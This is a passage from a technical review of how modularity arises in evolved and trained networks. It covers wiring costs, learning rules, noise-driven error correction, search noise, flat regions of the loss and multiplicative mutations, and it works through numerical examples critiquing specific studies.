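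The copied networks were modular by construction, so the experiment shows only that selection could plausibly keep modules that duplication had produced. The other runs show that small mutations can fail to find a modular design even when it is better. Tosh did not add a connection cost, so it remains unclear whether one would have made these larger networks modular.

### Learning rules and limited wiring

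Clune and colleagues' networks didn't learn during their lives. Bullinaria found in *Understanding the Emergence of Modularity in Neural Systems* that when networks do learn, whether modules evolve can depend on the learning rule. The input to Bullinaria's networks was one of nine patterns in one of nine positions on a 5 × 5 grid, and the networks had to identify both the pattern ("what") and its position ("where"). Each network learned by gradient descent, and its fitness depended on how quickly it learned. Evolution set the learning rates and how many hidden units served the "what" outputs, the "where" outputs or both.

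With squared error as the loss, evolution gave each task its own hidden units. With cross-entropy, a loss that penalises confident mistakes much more heavily, it made every hidden unit serve both tasks. The reason lies in how the two losses correct mistakes. If t is the correct output, o is the actual output and h is the activity of a hidden unit, the change in the connection between them is proportional to

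$$\text{squared error: } h\,(t-o)\,o(1-o) \qquad\qquad \text{cross-entropy: } h\,(t-o)$$

Suppose the correct output is 1 and the network gives 0.01. Leaving out h, the correction is 0.99 under cross-entropy but only about 0.0098 under squared error, a hundred times smaller. When two tasks share hidden units, learning one can cause mistakes in the other, and training with squared error corrects the worst of these slowly. Giving each task its own units prevents this interference. Training with cross-entropy corrects the mistakes quickly, so the networks can share units and benefit from the extra connections. These networks also learned faster than the modular ones trained with squared error, and when Bullinaria let the loss evolve, it became almost pure cross-entropy. Better learning can therefore remove the need for modules if there is no penalty for connections.

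Limited wiring restored them. Bullinaria capped the share of possible connections between the hidden units and the outputs, using networks with 72 hidden units. There were nine "what" outputs and nine "where" outputs, so a hidden unit that served one task used half of its possible connections, and a shared unit used all of them. If s is the proportion of shared units, the share of connections in use is

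$$f = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{s}{2}$$

A cap of 75 per cent thus leaves room for half of the units to be shared, and a cap of 50 per cent leaves room for none. Evolution mostly eliminated the shared units, although dropping individual connections at random could have kept more of them. The number of shared units fell almost linearly as the cap was lowered to one half, and stayed close to zero below that.

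Bullinaria also tried tasks in which networks had to classify a stream of new examples in two ways at once. One pair of tasks produced modules even without a cap on connections, and another did so only when connections were scarce. When networks were allowed fewer than half of the possible connections, modules evolved for all the tasks. Brains have far less than half of their possible connections, so Bullinaria concludes that limited wiring can explain their modularity whichever learning rule brains use. The modules in this model are simple, however, because each hidden unit could still receive every input and only the connections to the outputs were separate.

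### Trained networks whose units have positions

Researchers can also add a wiring cost to ordinary training. Most artificial units have no location, so swapping two units in a layer, together with their connections, changes neither the network's output nor the usual penalties on its weights. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, suspected that this is why artificial networks are less modular than brains. Their method, brain-inspired modular training, gives every unit a position and adds a wiring penalty to the loss:

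$$\text{loss} = \text{prediction error} + \lambda \sum_{i,j} d_{ij}\,|w_{ij}|$$

Here w_ij is the weight between units i and j, d_ij is the distance between them, and λ sets the strength of the wiring penalty. Gradient descent can shrink the weight of a long connection but cannot move the units it joins closer together. The program therefore periodically swaps units within a layer wherever a swap lowers the penalty.

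In one test, a network with four inputs had to compute two formulas, each using a different pair of inputs. It split into two parallel modules, one for each formula. In a similar comparison, a standard penalty on the size of the weights, which ignores distance, produced a sparse network without modules. The method usually reduced accuracy only slightly. Accuracy at recognising handwritten digits fell from 98.5 to 98.0 per cent, though the error on one formula rose about tenfold.

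The modules did not always correspond to sub-tasks. A network trained to add numbers and give the remainder after division by 59 developed three visible modules. Removing any one cut accuracy from 100 per cent to between 15 and 34 per cent. Liu and colleagues interpret the modules' outputs as votes that combine to give a single answer.

*Growing Brains* (Liu, Khona and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to a recurrent network, in which units also send signals back to one another over time. The researchers arranged 400 hidden units in a square grid and trained the network on 20 tasks that shared sub-problems and were modelled on experiments with rodents and monkeys. About 100 units ended up being important for the tasks, and units active in similar tasks formed patches on the grid.

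To test whether this could be due to chance, the team counted the units with no neighbour from the same functional group and compared this count with those from 10,000 random rearrangements of the important units. The network trained with the length penalty and swapping had far fewer isolated units than its random rearrangements did. Networks trained with a plain weight penalty, or with no penalty, looked no different from chance. A harder set of 84 tasks gave similar results.

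Liu and colleagues call this anatomical modularity, but it is different from what Q measures. Earlier work had found functional groups in recurrent networks trained without a wiring cost. Adding the cost placed the members of each group next to one another, which is close to what the penalty and the swaps directly reward. The result is good evidence that wiring costs might explain why a brain's visual and motor areas are in different places, but weaker evidence that these costs create the functional groups themselves.

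It also matters that the program could move units. Béna and Goodman note that two studies training spatial networks to use less wiring produced modules only with an additional regulariser (another term in the loss) or a special optimisation technique. Clune and colleagues' networks had similar help, because the program placed their hidden units in the best positions before it calculated the connection cost. It is still unknown whether a simple penalty on wiring is enough without such help.

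### Falling costs without rising modularity

Dehghani (2026) separates saving wire from forming modules in *Evolutionary Optimization Reveals Structural Constraints on Reservoir Architecture for Spatiotemporal Chaos*. Dehghani evolved reservoirs, which are recurrent networks with fixed random connections where training adjusts only the output weights, to predict a chaotic pattern that changes over space and time. Selection acted only on prediction error, yet the average connection cost fell from about 68 to 29, with half of the drop in the first six or seven generations. This cost combined the total strength of the connections, their density and the length of the paths between units.

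Average modularity (Q) stayed within 0.002 of zero from the first generation on, and the raw values ranged only from −0.028 to 0.036. Dehghani describes this narrow band as intermediate, at 0.44 on a scale from the lowest value in the population to the highest, and argues that selection held modularity there. But 0.44 on that scale is a Q of almost exactly zero, so these networks had practically no modular structure for selection to preserve.

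This is unsurprising given the set-up. Evolution could change only five settings, such as the size of the network and the average number of connections per unit, and the program then drew the individual connections at random. Evolution could therefore make the whole network sparser, but it could not remove the links between two groups of units while keeping the links within them. In Clune and colleagues' experiment, each mutation acted on a particular connection. Selection for less wiring seems to produce modules only if evolution can alter particular connections.

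### Modules in systems without wires

Many modular systems have no wires. A bacterium's signalling proteins drift through the cell, and a protein that switches on a gene doesn't need a longer connection to reach a distant gene. If modules arise mainly because they reduce wiring, it is not obvious why these systems have them.

Clune and colleagues suggest that such networks have other costs. An extra step in a signalling pathway may delay an urgent response. Only a limited number of regulatory proteins can bind near a gene, and additional binding sites make the genome longer to copy. A protein also has limited surface area for binding to other proteins. These ideas are plausible, but Clune and colleagues present them as hypotheses for future work. The wiring explanation is therefore much better supported for brains than for bacteria.

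Gene networks may also become sparse without any penalty on connections, through the multiplicative mutations described in the previous section. According to Friedlander and colleagues, bacteria and yeast have less than 1 per cent of the possible regulatory links between their genes. They also give a physical reason why mutations multiply the strength of a link. A mutation adds to or subtracts from the energy with which two molecules bind, and binding strength depends exponentially on that energy, so each mutation multiplies the strength by some factor.

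This seems to conflict with Clune and colleagues' finding that frequent deletions didn't thin their networks. The results may differ because of how links disappear. In their main set-up, the weakest possible connection had a strength of 1, so a deletion removed it in one step and could ruin a working network. Under multiplication, a link can weaken while others gradually take over its function.

Sparse wiring need not be modular, since a few links can be spread evenly over a whole network. *On the role of sparseness* tested how the two are related, using simulated gene networks and data from real ones. It concluded that sparseness is neither necessary nor sufficient for modularity in these networks, though it strengthens the effect of selection for several patterns.

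## Noise in the working network

If one unit in a network misfires, the error can spread to every unit that receives its output, and then to the units that receive theirs. A network with unreliable parts might therefore do better without the connections it doesn't need, even if connections carried no penalty. The idea is old, but McCourt, Fiete and Chuang (2023), in *Noisy dynamical systems evolve error correcting codes and modularity*, note that experiments demonstrating it are rare. Their own experiment is the strongest evidence for it. An earlier experiment, by Boye Annfelt Høverstad, used neural networks like those in the previous sections.

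### Errors made while building a network

In a doctoral thesis on evolved neural networks, Høverstad (2010) concluded that modular networks are better than non-modular ones only under certain conditions. One such condition is random noise in the translation from genome to network. Høverstad's 2011 article in the journal Artificial Life describes networks evolved to perform a classification task with separable parts. The program added this noise to the connection strengths when it turned each genome into a network, and the networks evolved modular wiring.

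A genome's encoding can favour modules directly, for instance if a single mutation can copy a whole group of units, so Høverstad distinguishes the modularity of the genome from the modularity of the network it produces. The encoding in this case did not favour modules, so only the noise and the task could favour modular wiring.

This is construction noise, so a genome that works only when every connection has exactly the right strength will usually do badly.

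The retina task shows why this could favour modules. Suppose a detector for the left side also receives the four right pixels, through connections whose effects cancel out. Without noise, these connections do no harm. But suppose each connection strength has an independent random error with standard deviation s. When all eight pixels are on, the error in the detector's total input has a standard deviation of √8 × s, or about 2.8s. With only the four left connections, this falls to √4 × s, or 2s, and the detector loses no useful information.

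Tosh and *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills* both list noise in connection strengths among the proposed causes of modularity. Construction noise can evidently produce modularity where the task alone does not, at least in small networks.

### Noise combined with changing goals

In *Analysis of Modular Network Evolution and Application to Smart-grid Design*, Ikemoto summarises two kinds of model that add noise to a network's activity. The first, from a 2014 *Physical Review E* article with Kosuke Sekiyama, combines noise with modularly varying goals. In its simplest version the network is linear, meaning each unit passes on a weighted sum of its inputs, and the equations can be solved exactly. Selection for robustness leads this network to balance its sensitivity to several sources of noise. If the goals are modular, the network also becomes modular.

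Balance is necessary because protecting a network from one source of noise can expose it to another. *Optimal regulator dredges underlying modularity in Input-outputs* (2012) reports this trade-off in a linear model with disturbances from inside and outside the network. A single unit is enough to show how it can arise. Suppose that the unit's activity decays at rate k and that its input arrives through a connection of strength b. With a steady input, the activity settles at b/k times the input, so a unit that has to reproduce its input needs b = k. If rapid random disturbances of strength σₑ arrive with the input, and others of strength σᵢ arise in the unit itself, the variance of its activity is

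$$\frac{k\,\sigma_e^2}{2} + \frac{\sigma_i^2}{2k}$$

Faster decay removes internal errors sooner, but it requires a stronger connection, which lets in more noise from outside. The variance is lowest when the two terms are equal. If σₑ is 1 and σᵢ is 2, the variance is lowest at k = 2, where it is 2, and rises to 2.5 at k = 1 or k = 4. All three settings give the right average output, so selection for the right average alone would not favor any of them.

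Noise doesn't always favour the modular solution. In the two-by-two model of Kashtan and colleagues, the first goal was to turn the input (1, 1) into the output (1, 1). If each input carries independent noise with variance σ², an output that reads only its own input, at strength 1, also has variance σ². An output that reads both inputs at strength ½ has half that variance, σ²/4 + σ²/4 = σ²/2, because averaging two noisy copies of the same value cancels some of the noise. The non-modular system is therefore more robust until a second goal makes the inputs differ.

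Kashtan and colleagues' model also became modular under alternating goals without noise. The 2014 result therefore shows that noise and modular goals can work together, but not that noise can replace the change in goals.

The second kind of model uses non-linear units. In *Evolution of Modular Networks Under Selection for Non-Linearly Denoising*, Ikemoto and Sekiyama studied units that saturate, meaning their output levels off at an upper and a lower limit. A unit near either limit hardly responds to a small disturbance, so it removes noise that a linear unit would pass on. Ikemoto and Sekiyama report that modular networks can evolve in this model when the goals are modular and the units saturate.

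### Networks that correct their own errors

McCourt and colleagues kept the goal fixed. They evolved Boolean networks, in which every unit is either on or off. Biologists first used these networks as models of gene regulation. At each time step, a table determines a unit's next state from the current states of a few other units. With three inputs, the table has eight entries, one for each combination of input states. The genome contains all the tables and connections, so this is a direct encoding. There are about 10⁴⁰ possible networks of eight units with up to three inputs each.

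The noise occurs while the network is operating. After every update except the last, each unit has a probability of about 0.01 of flipping to the opposite state, independently of the others.

In the simplest task, the network has to compute the AND of two inputs. The program sets two units to the input values and the rest to "off", runs the network for a number of noisy steps and one final step without noise, and reads the answer from an output unit. The number of steps varies a little at random, so the network has to reach the right answer and hold it. The fitness measure is the probability of a wrong answer, averaged over all inputs and the noise.

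Holding even a single bit is difficult in these conditions. If one unit stores the answer for ten steps, the chance that noise flips it at least once is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or nearly 10 per cent. Engineers solve this problem with error-correcting codes, which store a message with enough redundancy to recover it when some parts go wrong. The simplest code keeps three copies of a bit and takes the majority. If each copy is wrong with probability p, the majority is wrong with probability

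$$3p^2 - 2p^3$$

For p = 0.01 this is about 0.0003, more than thirty times lower than a single copy's error rate. Halving p makes failures about four times rarer, because two copies have to fail together.

Evolution found codes that work on the same principle, although the fitness measure doesn't directly reward them. In a typical AND network, the eight units form one pattern, or codeword, for "true" and the exact opposite pattern for "false". Because the two codewords differ in all eight units, a few flips still leave the network much closer to the right one, and it usually returns there within one or two steps. The same eight units encode the inputs, compute the answer and protect it, whereas an engineered computer might use separate circuits for these jobs.

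McCourt and colleagues evolved 150 populations from random networks on the AND and XOR tasks, and included every population in their results. On both tasks, over 80 per cent of the evolved networks had an error rate below the rate at which noise flips a single unit. The median error rate was almost ten times lower than this flip rate. As noise decreased, errors in the best networks fell more than proportionally, as they do in the three-copy code. XOR was harder than AND. According to the supplement, XOR networks needed up to four inputs per unit to reach low error rates, and their codewords typically differed in seven of the eight units. Combining the genomes of two parents was hardly better than mutation alone.

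None of this requires modules. A single AND has no sub-tasks, and the networks that computed it had little visible structure. If noise produces modules, the task must have separate parts.

### Two computations in one network

The parallel AND task has two such parts. The network receives two pairs of inputs and has to compute the AND of each pair. McCourt and colleagues found that, with noise, evolution produced two modules with no links between them, each containing one pair of inputs and the matching output. Without noise, the evolved networks looked like random graphs.

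Only the noise differed between the two conditions; the task and the limit on the number of inputs per unit were the same. This makes the comparison better evidence for the effect of noise than a model in which the goals also change. It also removes a possible alternative explanation, that the networks became modular because they had to settle into a steady state. Bongard (2011) reports that selection for settling into a steady state made robot controllers built from on-off units modular. Networks in the parallel AND task also have to reach an answer and stay there, but the noiseless ones did so without becoming modular.

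In two further tasks, the structure of the networks also closely matched the structure of the problem. In one of these, the shared AND task, the two computations have an input in common. The noisy networks generally split into two modules, connected only to pass on the value of the shared input. In one example, the modules had the same number of units and each had its own error-correcting code, so they were separate in function as well as in structure.

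In the sequential AND task, the two answers depend on each other, and only the combinations 00, 01 and 11 can occur. The wiring again reflected the task, but this time the network stored the result in a single code spread across its units.

A shared code is better here because it can correct more errors. Suppose 12 units store the result. If two modules of six units each stored one answer, the codewords for 00 and 01 would differ in only six units, because the first module would be in the same state for both. A code that uses all 12 units together can make every pair of codewords differ in eight. It is therefore guaranteed to correct up to three flips in any codeword, while the separate modules are guaranteed to correct only two. Noise favours redundancy, but whether the redundancy forms separate modules depends on whether the answers vary independently.

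### Why errors favour missing connections

McCourt and colleagues propose that noise penalises connections because errors spread further and faster in densely connected networks. In the parallel AND networks, a flip in one module cannot affect the other's answer because no connection links them.

A majority vote illustrates how much difference a single connection can make. Suppose that a unit takes the majority of three units in its own module, each of which is wrong with probability 0.01. As in the three-copy code, it goes wrong about 0.03 per cent of the time. Now replace one of the three inputs with a unit from the other module, whose state is unrelated and matches the correct answer only half of the time. When it happens to match, both of the remaining inputs must fail to produce an error. When it doesn't, one failure is enough. The average error rate is

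$$\tfrac{1}{2}p^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(2p - p^2\right) = p$$

or 1 per cent. The unit's inputs have stopped protecting it, and it now does no better than if it simply copied one unit in its own module.

This also suggests why modules are densely connected inside. Units in the same module hold information about the same answer, so connections between them can correct errors. A connection from another module adds a source of error but no information that could help. Noise can therefore favour dense connections within modules and sparse connections between them, whereas a penalty on connections discourages links within modules as well as between them.

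Extra units are also a risk, because each one can fail. To study a larger problem, McCourt and colleagues started with random networks that already computed a function of six bits without noise, then evolved them with noise. In their example, evolution removed many of the original units, which had apparently contributed nothing to the answer, and two of the remaining units were clearly separated from the rest.

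The argument is weaker for units with graded activity, because a connection can dilute an error as well as spread it. Suppose two linear units carry two signals to two outputs. In a modular design, each unit feeds one output at strength 1, so an error of size 1 in a unit reaches one output at full size. In a mixed design, each unit holds a mixture of the signals and feeds both outputs at a strength of about 0.71, with signs chosen so that the outputs recover the original signals. The same error then reaches both outputs at size 0.71. The total squared error is 1 in both cases, so noise gives no reason to prefer the modular design. In a Boolean network, an error is always a complete flip, so it can't be divided among several units this way.

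### Fewer lethal mutations

The success of the search is harder to explain. Each population produced about 100 variants per generation for about a million generations, or 10⁸ networks in all. That is one in 10³² of the possible eight-unit networks. Yet most populations evolved good codes. McCourt and colleagues had expected many to get stuck at poor solutions, where every small change makes the code worse.

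Their explanation is that error correction protects a network from mutations as well as noise. A mutation might change one of the 64 table entries in a network of eight units with three inputs each. The affected unit will then respond wrongly whenever its inputs match that entry. This affects the rest of the network much as a random flip would, so a network that can repair random flips can often repair these errors too.

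To test this, McCourt and colleagues mutated the tables and connections of networks that had evolved to compute AND. They called a mutation lethal if a network that had computed AND perfectly without noise could no longer do so. Most mutations were lethal in networks without error correction, but only a small percentage were in networks with it. Error-correcting networks were as likely to survive three successive table mutations as the others were to survive one.

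These figures suggest that the protection wears out. Suppose a network without error correction survives fewer than half of single mutations, and an error-correcting network survives three mutations equally often. If each mutation carries the same independent risk, the error-correcting network must have a risk of failure of over 20 per cent per mutation. That seems too high for "a small percentage". More likely, the first mutation uses up some of the redundancy and leaves the network more vulnerable to the next.

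A population that can survive several mutations can explore further. Suppose a better code requires two changes, and the first would ruin an ordinary network. A network with some error correction can survive the first change and later acquire the second. McCourt and colleagues also found that the fraction of lethal mutations fell as networks became more reliable, so each improvement could make the next one easier to reach. They call this "error correction enhanced evolvability". The process needs noise to start, because a weak code has no advantage without it.

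This avoids the main objection to evolvability as a cause of modularity, because error correction already reduces mistakes in the current generation. As a side effect, it also makes the network more tolerant of mutations.

*Shaping Robust System through Evolution* (2008) found a similar link between tolerance of noise and tolerance of mutation in gene networks. Networks that evolved under weak noise often failed to reach their target pattern of gene activity when the noise was stronger or a mutation changed the network. Networks that evolved under strong noise reached the target from more starting states, and small changes to them did less damage. Populations maintained the highest fitness only when the noise exceeded a critical level.

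Noise can also slow adaptation. Draghi and Whitlock point out that it makes reproductive success depend more on luck, which reduces the effective population size. The smaller this size, the more chance, rather than selection, determines which genes survive. Noise speeds up evolution overall only if the wider search outweighs the weaker selection.

The mutation tests are good evidence that error correction makes networks robust, but weaker evidence about modularity, because the tested networks computed a single AND and had no modules. McCourt and colleagues did not directly measure whether error-correcting networks evolve improvements faster than others. Their definition of a lethal mutation ignores noise, so a mutation that counts as harmless might still make a network less reliable in the noisy conditions in which it evolved, and selection would then tend to remove that mutation. Tolerance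 of mutations may explain how such good networks evolved, but the case for modules rests mainly on how errors spread.

Noise and changing goals have different effects on how well networks tolerate mutations. Parter and colleagues' circuits became more fragile under changing goals, while error-correcting networks became less fragile. Yeast seems to resemble the error-correcting networks, since McCourt and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers deleted its genes one at a time and found that only 19 per cent were necessary for survival. This is weak evidence about the origin of modules, though, because many genes that aren't needed in a laboratory may be needed in the wild.

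### Small networks and one kind of noise

McCourt and colleagues conclude that noise alone can be enough to produce modular structure. In their experiments, however, every task could already be divided into parts. Parallel AND consists of two unrelated problems, so the ideal network is two separate networks. The retina task divides less cleanly, because the network must combine the answers from the left and right sides. The experiments therefore support the narrower conclusion that noise can produce modules when a fixed task has separable parts, with neither changing goals nor an explicit connection cost. This is still a substantial result, because selection for performance alone often fails to produce modules.

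The networks were also tiny. Evolving even these required trillions of simulated networks and several months of computing on graphics processors, and McCourt and colleagues say that networks many times larger are out of reach with their method. Tosh notes that most models of the evolution of modularity have had 50 units or fewer, while even fairly small biological networks can have thousands. Larger networks have more room for redundancy but also more paths along which errors can spread, so it is hard to predict how the balance would change. The six-bit example is encouraging, but it started from a network that already worked.

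It is also unclear how reliably modules appear. The statistics from 150 populations are for single AND and XOR computations, and the evidence for modules comes mostly from example networks. A distribution of Q across many noisy and noiseless populations would show how often separation is complete.

The results cover only one kind of noise, at roughly one level. Every unit failed independently with the same probability, which is ideal for error correction because the healthy units can outweigh a faulty one. If neighbouring units tended to fail together, a module's redundancy would protect it less, and spreading an answer more widely might be safer. Unlike the noise in this model, noise in real neurons tends to grow with their activity.

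Finally, the noisy runs probably contained search noise as well. The program estimated each network's error rate by running it several hundred times from each starting input, with different random flips. If a network with a true error rate of 0.1 per cent is tested 5,000 times, the expected number of failures is 5, with a standard deviation of about 2.2. The same network could easily fail three times in one set of 5,000 trials and seven times in the next. In the noiseless runs, a network's score was the same every time. The two conditions therefore differed both in how the networks operated and in how reliably selection could identify the better network.

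## Randomness in the search itself

Search noise can influence which networks survive, because evolution and gradient descent keep changing a network after it reaches a good score. The noise doesn't affect how well a finished network works. But if modular networks are harder to ruin with a small random change, a noisy search should tend to end up with them, even when non-modular networks perform equally well.

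Suppose two networks have perfect scores, but 60 per cent of mutations break the first and only 30 per cent break the second. If every offspring has one mutation, 40 per cent of the first network's offspring work, compared with 70 per cent of the second's. If offspring inherit their parent's tolerance of mutations, the second network has about 270 (1.75¹⁰) times as many working descendants after ten generations. Biologists call this tolerance mutational robustness.

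The counterpart in gradient descent is a flat region, where small changes to the weights barely affect the loss. Near a minimum, moving weight i a distance x from its best value raises the loss by about ½hᵢx², where hᵢ is the curvature of the loss in that direction. If random batches keep every weight jittering independently with variance s², the average increase in the loss is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,s^2 \sum_i h_i$$

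A search that keeps jittering therefore has a lower average loss where the total curvature is small.

The last and weakest step of the argument is that modules make a network less sensitive to changes. In a modular retina network, a change to the left detector cannot disturb the right one, while in a non-modular network a single change may disturb both.

### Other ways to tolerate random changes

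Confining the damage helps only if a partly correct network gets some credit. If a network must get both answers right to survive, breaking one is as bad as breaking both. A tangled network may also spread the damage, so that each answer suffers less.

The two linear designs from the previous section, which carry two signals to two outputs, show how these effects can cancel out when the errors are in the connections instead of the units. Counting both layers, the modular design has four connections of strength 1, and the mixed design has eight of strength 0.71. If every possible connection receives an independent random error with variance s², and the inputs have unit variance, the average squared error at the outputs rises by about

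$$2s^2 \sum w^2$$

where the sum runs over the strengths w of all connections. The sum of squares is 4 in both designs, so both are equally sensitive. A modular network with first-layer connections of strength 2 and second-layer connections of strength ½ also gives the right outputs, but its sum of squares is 8.5, so it is more than twice as sensitive as the mixed design. What matters here is the size of the weights, not how they are arranged.

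If missing connections stay missing, the modular design has only four connections that can change, so its average error is half that of the mixed design. But this advantage comes from sparse wiring, and a sparse network need not be modular.

Redundancy also makes networks tolerant of mutations. McCourt and colleagues' error-correcting networks survived most mutations, although the networks in that test had no modules. *Information Loss --> Basin flatness* describes another source of flatness in trained networks, which is that they discard information that distinguishes one training example from another. Weights that affect only the discarded information can change freely.

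Another argument is that modules themselves produce flat regions. A module may contain many connections but pass on only a little information, such as whether there is an object on the left, so many changes inside it should leave its output the same. But the whole retina network also outputs only yes or no, so the same argument applies to a tangled network treated as one large module.

The AI Safety Camp team that had failed to replicate Kashtan and Alon's retina result tested this idea on the same task. In 2022 it reported that modular solutions seemed to lie in broader, flatter regions, but it gave no figures and asked others to replicate the finding. A fair test would compare modular and tangled networks with the same number of connections and similar weights, since a difference in either could explain the flatness. A later post, *Basin broadness depends on the size and number of orthogonal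 features* (McDougall, Avery and Bushnaq, 2022), relates flatness to the features a network computes, not to whether its wiring divides into modules.

A search for flat regions may not find modular networks, even if they are flatter than tangled ones. Suppose a modular network is ten times as likely as a tangled one to be flat, but there are a thousand tangled networks for every modular one. Then about 99 per cent of the flat networks are tangled. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, report that many of a trained network's parameters play no part in its computation, and that theory predicts a bias towards such solutions. This supports the claim that searches end up in flat regions, but not the claim that the networks there are modular.

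### Gentler selection in the ten-gene model

Qin and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that a noisier search can produce more modular networks. They kept Espinosa-Soto and Wagner's ten-gene task but replaced the original search with a standard evolutionary algorithm. In their first runs, modularity fell after selection began to favour the second pattern, the opposite of the original result. It rose again when they made selection less strict.

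They had made selection strict in two ways. The program copied the ten best networks, called an elite, unchanged into the next generation. It also chose parents by tournament, which means picking a few networks at random and letting the best one reproduce. Larger tournaments make selection stricter. The gentler alternative was proportional selection, in which a network's chance of reproducing is proportional to its fitness. When networks have similar fitness, this is close to choosing at random.

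The researchers then varied the search, with 40 runs per treatment. The baseline used proportional selection and crossover, which combines the genomes of two parents. It had no elite, and the disturbed patterns were new every generation.

| Search | Q | Best fitness |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.339 | 0.9488 |
| Elite of ten | 0.274 | 0.9472 |
| Tournaments of two | 0.370 | 0.9404 |
| Tournaments of three | 0.362 | 0.9404 |
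| Tournaments of ten | 0.278 | 0.9371 |
| Same disturbed patterns every generation | 0.295 | 0.9379 |
| Crossover that can mix links between modules | 0.292 | 0.9446 |
| No crossover | 0.196 | 0.9476 |

Qin and colleagues calculated Q for the known division into two sets of five genes, so sparse wiring could not raise Q by making a more favourable division possible. If both sets have the same number of link ends, Q is the share of links inside the sets minus one half. On that assumption, the baseline networks had about 84 per cent of their links inside the sets, compared with 77 per cent for networks evolved with an elite.

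The effect of the elite was significant at the researchers' 1 per cent level. Tournaments of ten gave significantly lower Q than tournaments of three or proportional selection. The researchers did not compare tournaments of ten with tournaments of two, which gave almost the same Q as tournaments of three. The effect of redrawing the disturbed patterns was not significant at the 1 per cent level (p = 0.017), and its size is also uncertain. In a separate comparison of the fittest networks from the last generation, Q was 0.337 with redrawn patterns and 0.185 with fixed ones.

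Crossover had a larger effect than any of these changes. The baseline program cut the genomes at the known boundary between the two sets, so a network could inherit each set's internal links as a unit. This raised Q from 0.196 to 0.339. The experiments on selection used a search that already had this help finding the right division, so they don't show that noise would have the same effect without it.

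It is also unclear why gentler selection increased modularity. An elite protects fragile networks by copying them without mutations, so removing it could favour networks that tolerate mutation. But strict selection also lets one good network take over the population before the search has explored many alternatives, and that network is likely to be tangled because tangled networks are much more common.

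A further test fits the second explanation better. Qin and colleagues made 499 mutated copies of each run's final network and scored them on the same disturbed patterns. In the runs with fixed patterns, the best copies scored as well as the originals, with an average fitness of 0.9323. In the runs with new patterns every generation, even the best copies scored lower, averaging 0.9410 against 0.9461 for the originals. If noise had favoured tolerant networks, the noisy runs should have produced networks with more harmless mutations. The researchers suggest instead that fixed scores trapped populations on plateaus and that fluctuating scores helped them escape.

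### Better modular networks that evolution missed

Qin and colleagues took 40 fit but non-modular networks, one from each run, and deleted the links between the two sets of genes. This improved 24 of the networks. In one example, removing 20 per cent of the links raised fitness from 0.9472 to 0.9502. When the researchers removed the links one at a time, fitness usually rose steadily, so evolution did not have to pass through worse networks. The trimmed networks still had about 30 links on average, more than the mutation rule favoured, so mutations should have tended to remove links anyway.

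The fitness formula may explain much of this. If r is a network's average recovery score over the disturbed patterns, where 1 means perfect recovery, its fitness for one target pattern is

$$1 - e^{-3r}$$

which cannot exceed 0.9502. The trimmed network in the example had therefore reached the maximum. Before trimming, its recovery score was about 0.98, equivalent to three complete failures in 150 tests. A network that fails 2 per cent of the time passes 150 tests in a row about once in twenty attempts, so it would sometimes look perfect.

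Removing the last failures also brought little reward. Under proportional selection, a network with a fitness of 0.9502 leaves only about 0.3 per cent more copies than one with 0.9472. In a population of 100, chance usually outweighs an advantage of less than about 1 per cent. Qin and colleagues suspect that the changing scores also hid the path to modular networks, although modularity seemed to need changing scores to emerge. Noise can help a population leave a plateau and then hide small improvements.

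The researchers also saw a fitness comparison as evidence against modules, but the way they chose the networks meant that the less modular group could not have scored lower. From each run, they took the fittest of the most modular networks and the least modular of the fittest networks. The less modular group had higher average fitness, 0.9502 compared with 0.9482, but every network in it had been chosen for having the highest fitness in its run. A longer experiment with 15 genes and seven target patterns gave a similar result, but the comparison had the same flaw.

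These experiments support the claim that gentler selection leaves more of the links inside the right groups, but only in this model. They don't show that selection favored modular networks because they tolerate mutations. The trimming test suggests that modular networks had an ordinary fitness advantage, which a noisy search could miss.

### Mutations that keep small connections small

The size of random changes can also influence which networks a search finds. Friedlander and colleagues use this to explain why multiplicative mutations favour sparse networks and additive ones usually do not.

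The main reason is that multiplication changes small numbers less than large ones. Multiplying a strength of 1 by 0.9 changes it by 0.1, while multiplying a strength of 0.01 by 0.9 changes it by only 0.001. A connection that happens to become weak therefore tends to stay weak. Selection counters this by keeping networks in which the connection is strong, but only if other connections can't do the same job.

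Multiplication can also push strengths downwards. Suppose a mutation is equally likely to halve a strength or raise it by half. One mutation of each kind leaves 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 of the original strength, and ten of each leave less than 6 per cent. But Friedlander and colleagues also produced sparse networks without this imbalance, using a rule under which increases and decreases by the same factor were equally likely.

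Their main model had two layers of connections, described by tables of strengths A and B. One layer carried signals to regulatory proteins, and the other carried the proteins' effects to genes. The goal was for the two layers together to produce a given table G:

$$AB = G$$

Infinitely many pairs of tables satisfy this equation. When the goal had every signal affect every gene, multiplicative mutations produced as many zeros in the tables as the goal allowed. The resulting networks were sparse but not modular. With three signals, three proteins and three genes, for example, six of the 18 connections vanished.

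The networks became modular only when the goal was modular. If each signal should affect only one gene, the sparsest solution gives each signal its own protein and its own path. If the goal has separate blocks of signals and genes, the sparsest solution has matching blocks. With additive mutations, evolution reached the same goals with mixed connections. Friedlander and colleagues measured modularity by comparing the average strength of connections on and off these separate paths, so the result doesn't depend on Q.

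Mutations that multiply connection strengths favour the modular design because they hardly change connections near zero, so populations collect there. This can happen even if modular networks are no less sensitive to mutation. In the two-signal example above, if each connection's random error is proportional to its strength, the mixed and modular designs suffer equal damage on average.

Very strict selection could keep populations from finding the modular solution, much as it reduced modularity in Qin and colleagues' experiments. Populations sometimes got stuck with the wrong arrangement of strong connections. To escape, they had to strengthen a new connection while weakening an old one, which temporarily reduced modularity. If selection was too strict, they could not explore enough to escape.

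The result is stronger evidence for modules than a rise in Q alone, because the connections matched the parts of the goal. But its scope is narrower than that of the retina task, because the networks were linear and the modular goals consisted of completely independent problems, with no final step to combine the answers. Additive mutations could also make networks sparse if connection strengths could not become negative.

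### Random batches and simpler subnetworks

In gradient descent, the search noise comes from random batches. The gradient calculated from a batch estimates the gradient over all the data, with a random error that shrinks as the batch grows. If the examples are independent, a batch four times as large halves the typical error. The learning rate sets how far the weights move at each step, and therefore how much this error changes the network.

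Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Collapse*, found that batch noise can remove units from a network. Suppose a unit's incoming and outgoing weights are all zero, it has no other input, and its activation is zero when its total input is zero. Changing an outgoing weight has no effect because the unit outputs zero, and changing an incoming weight has no effect because the outgoing weights are zero. The gradient for these weights is therefore zero on every batch, so the unit stays off.

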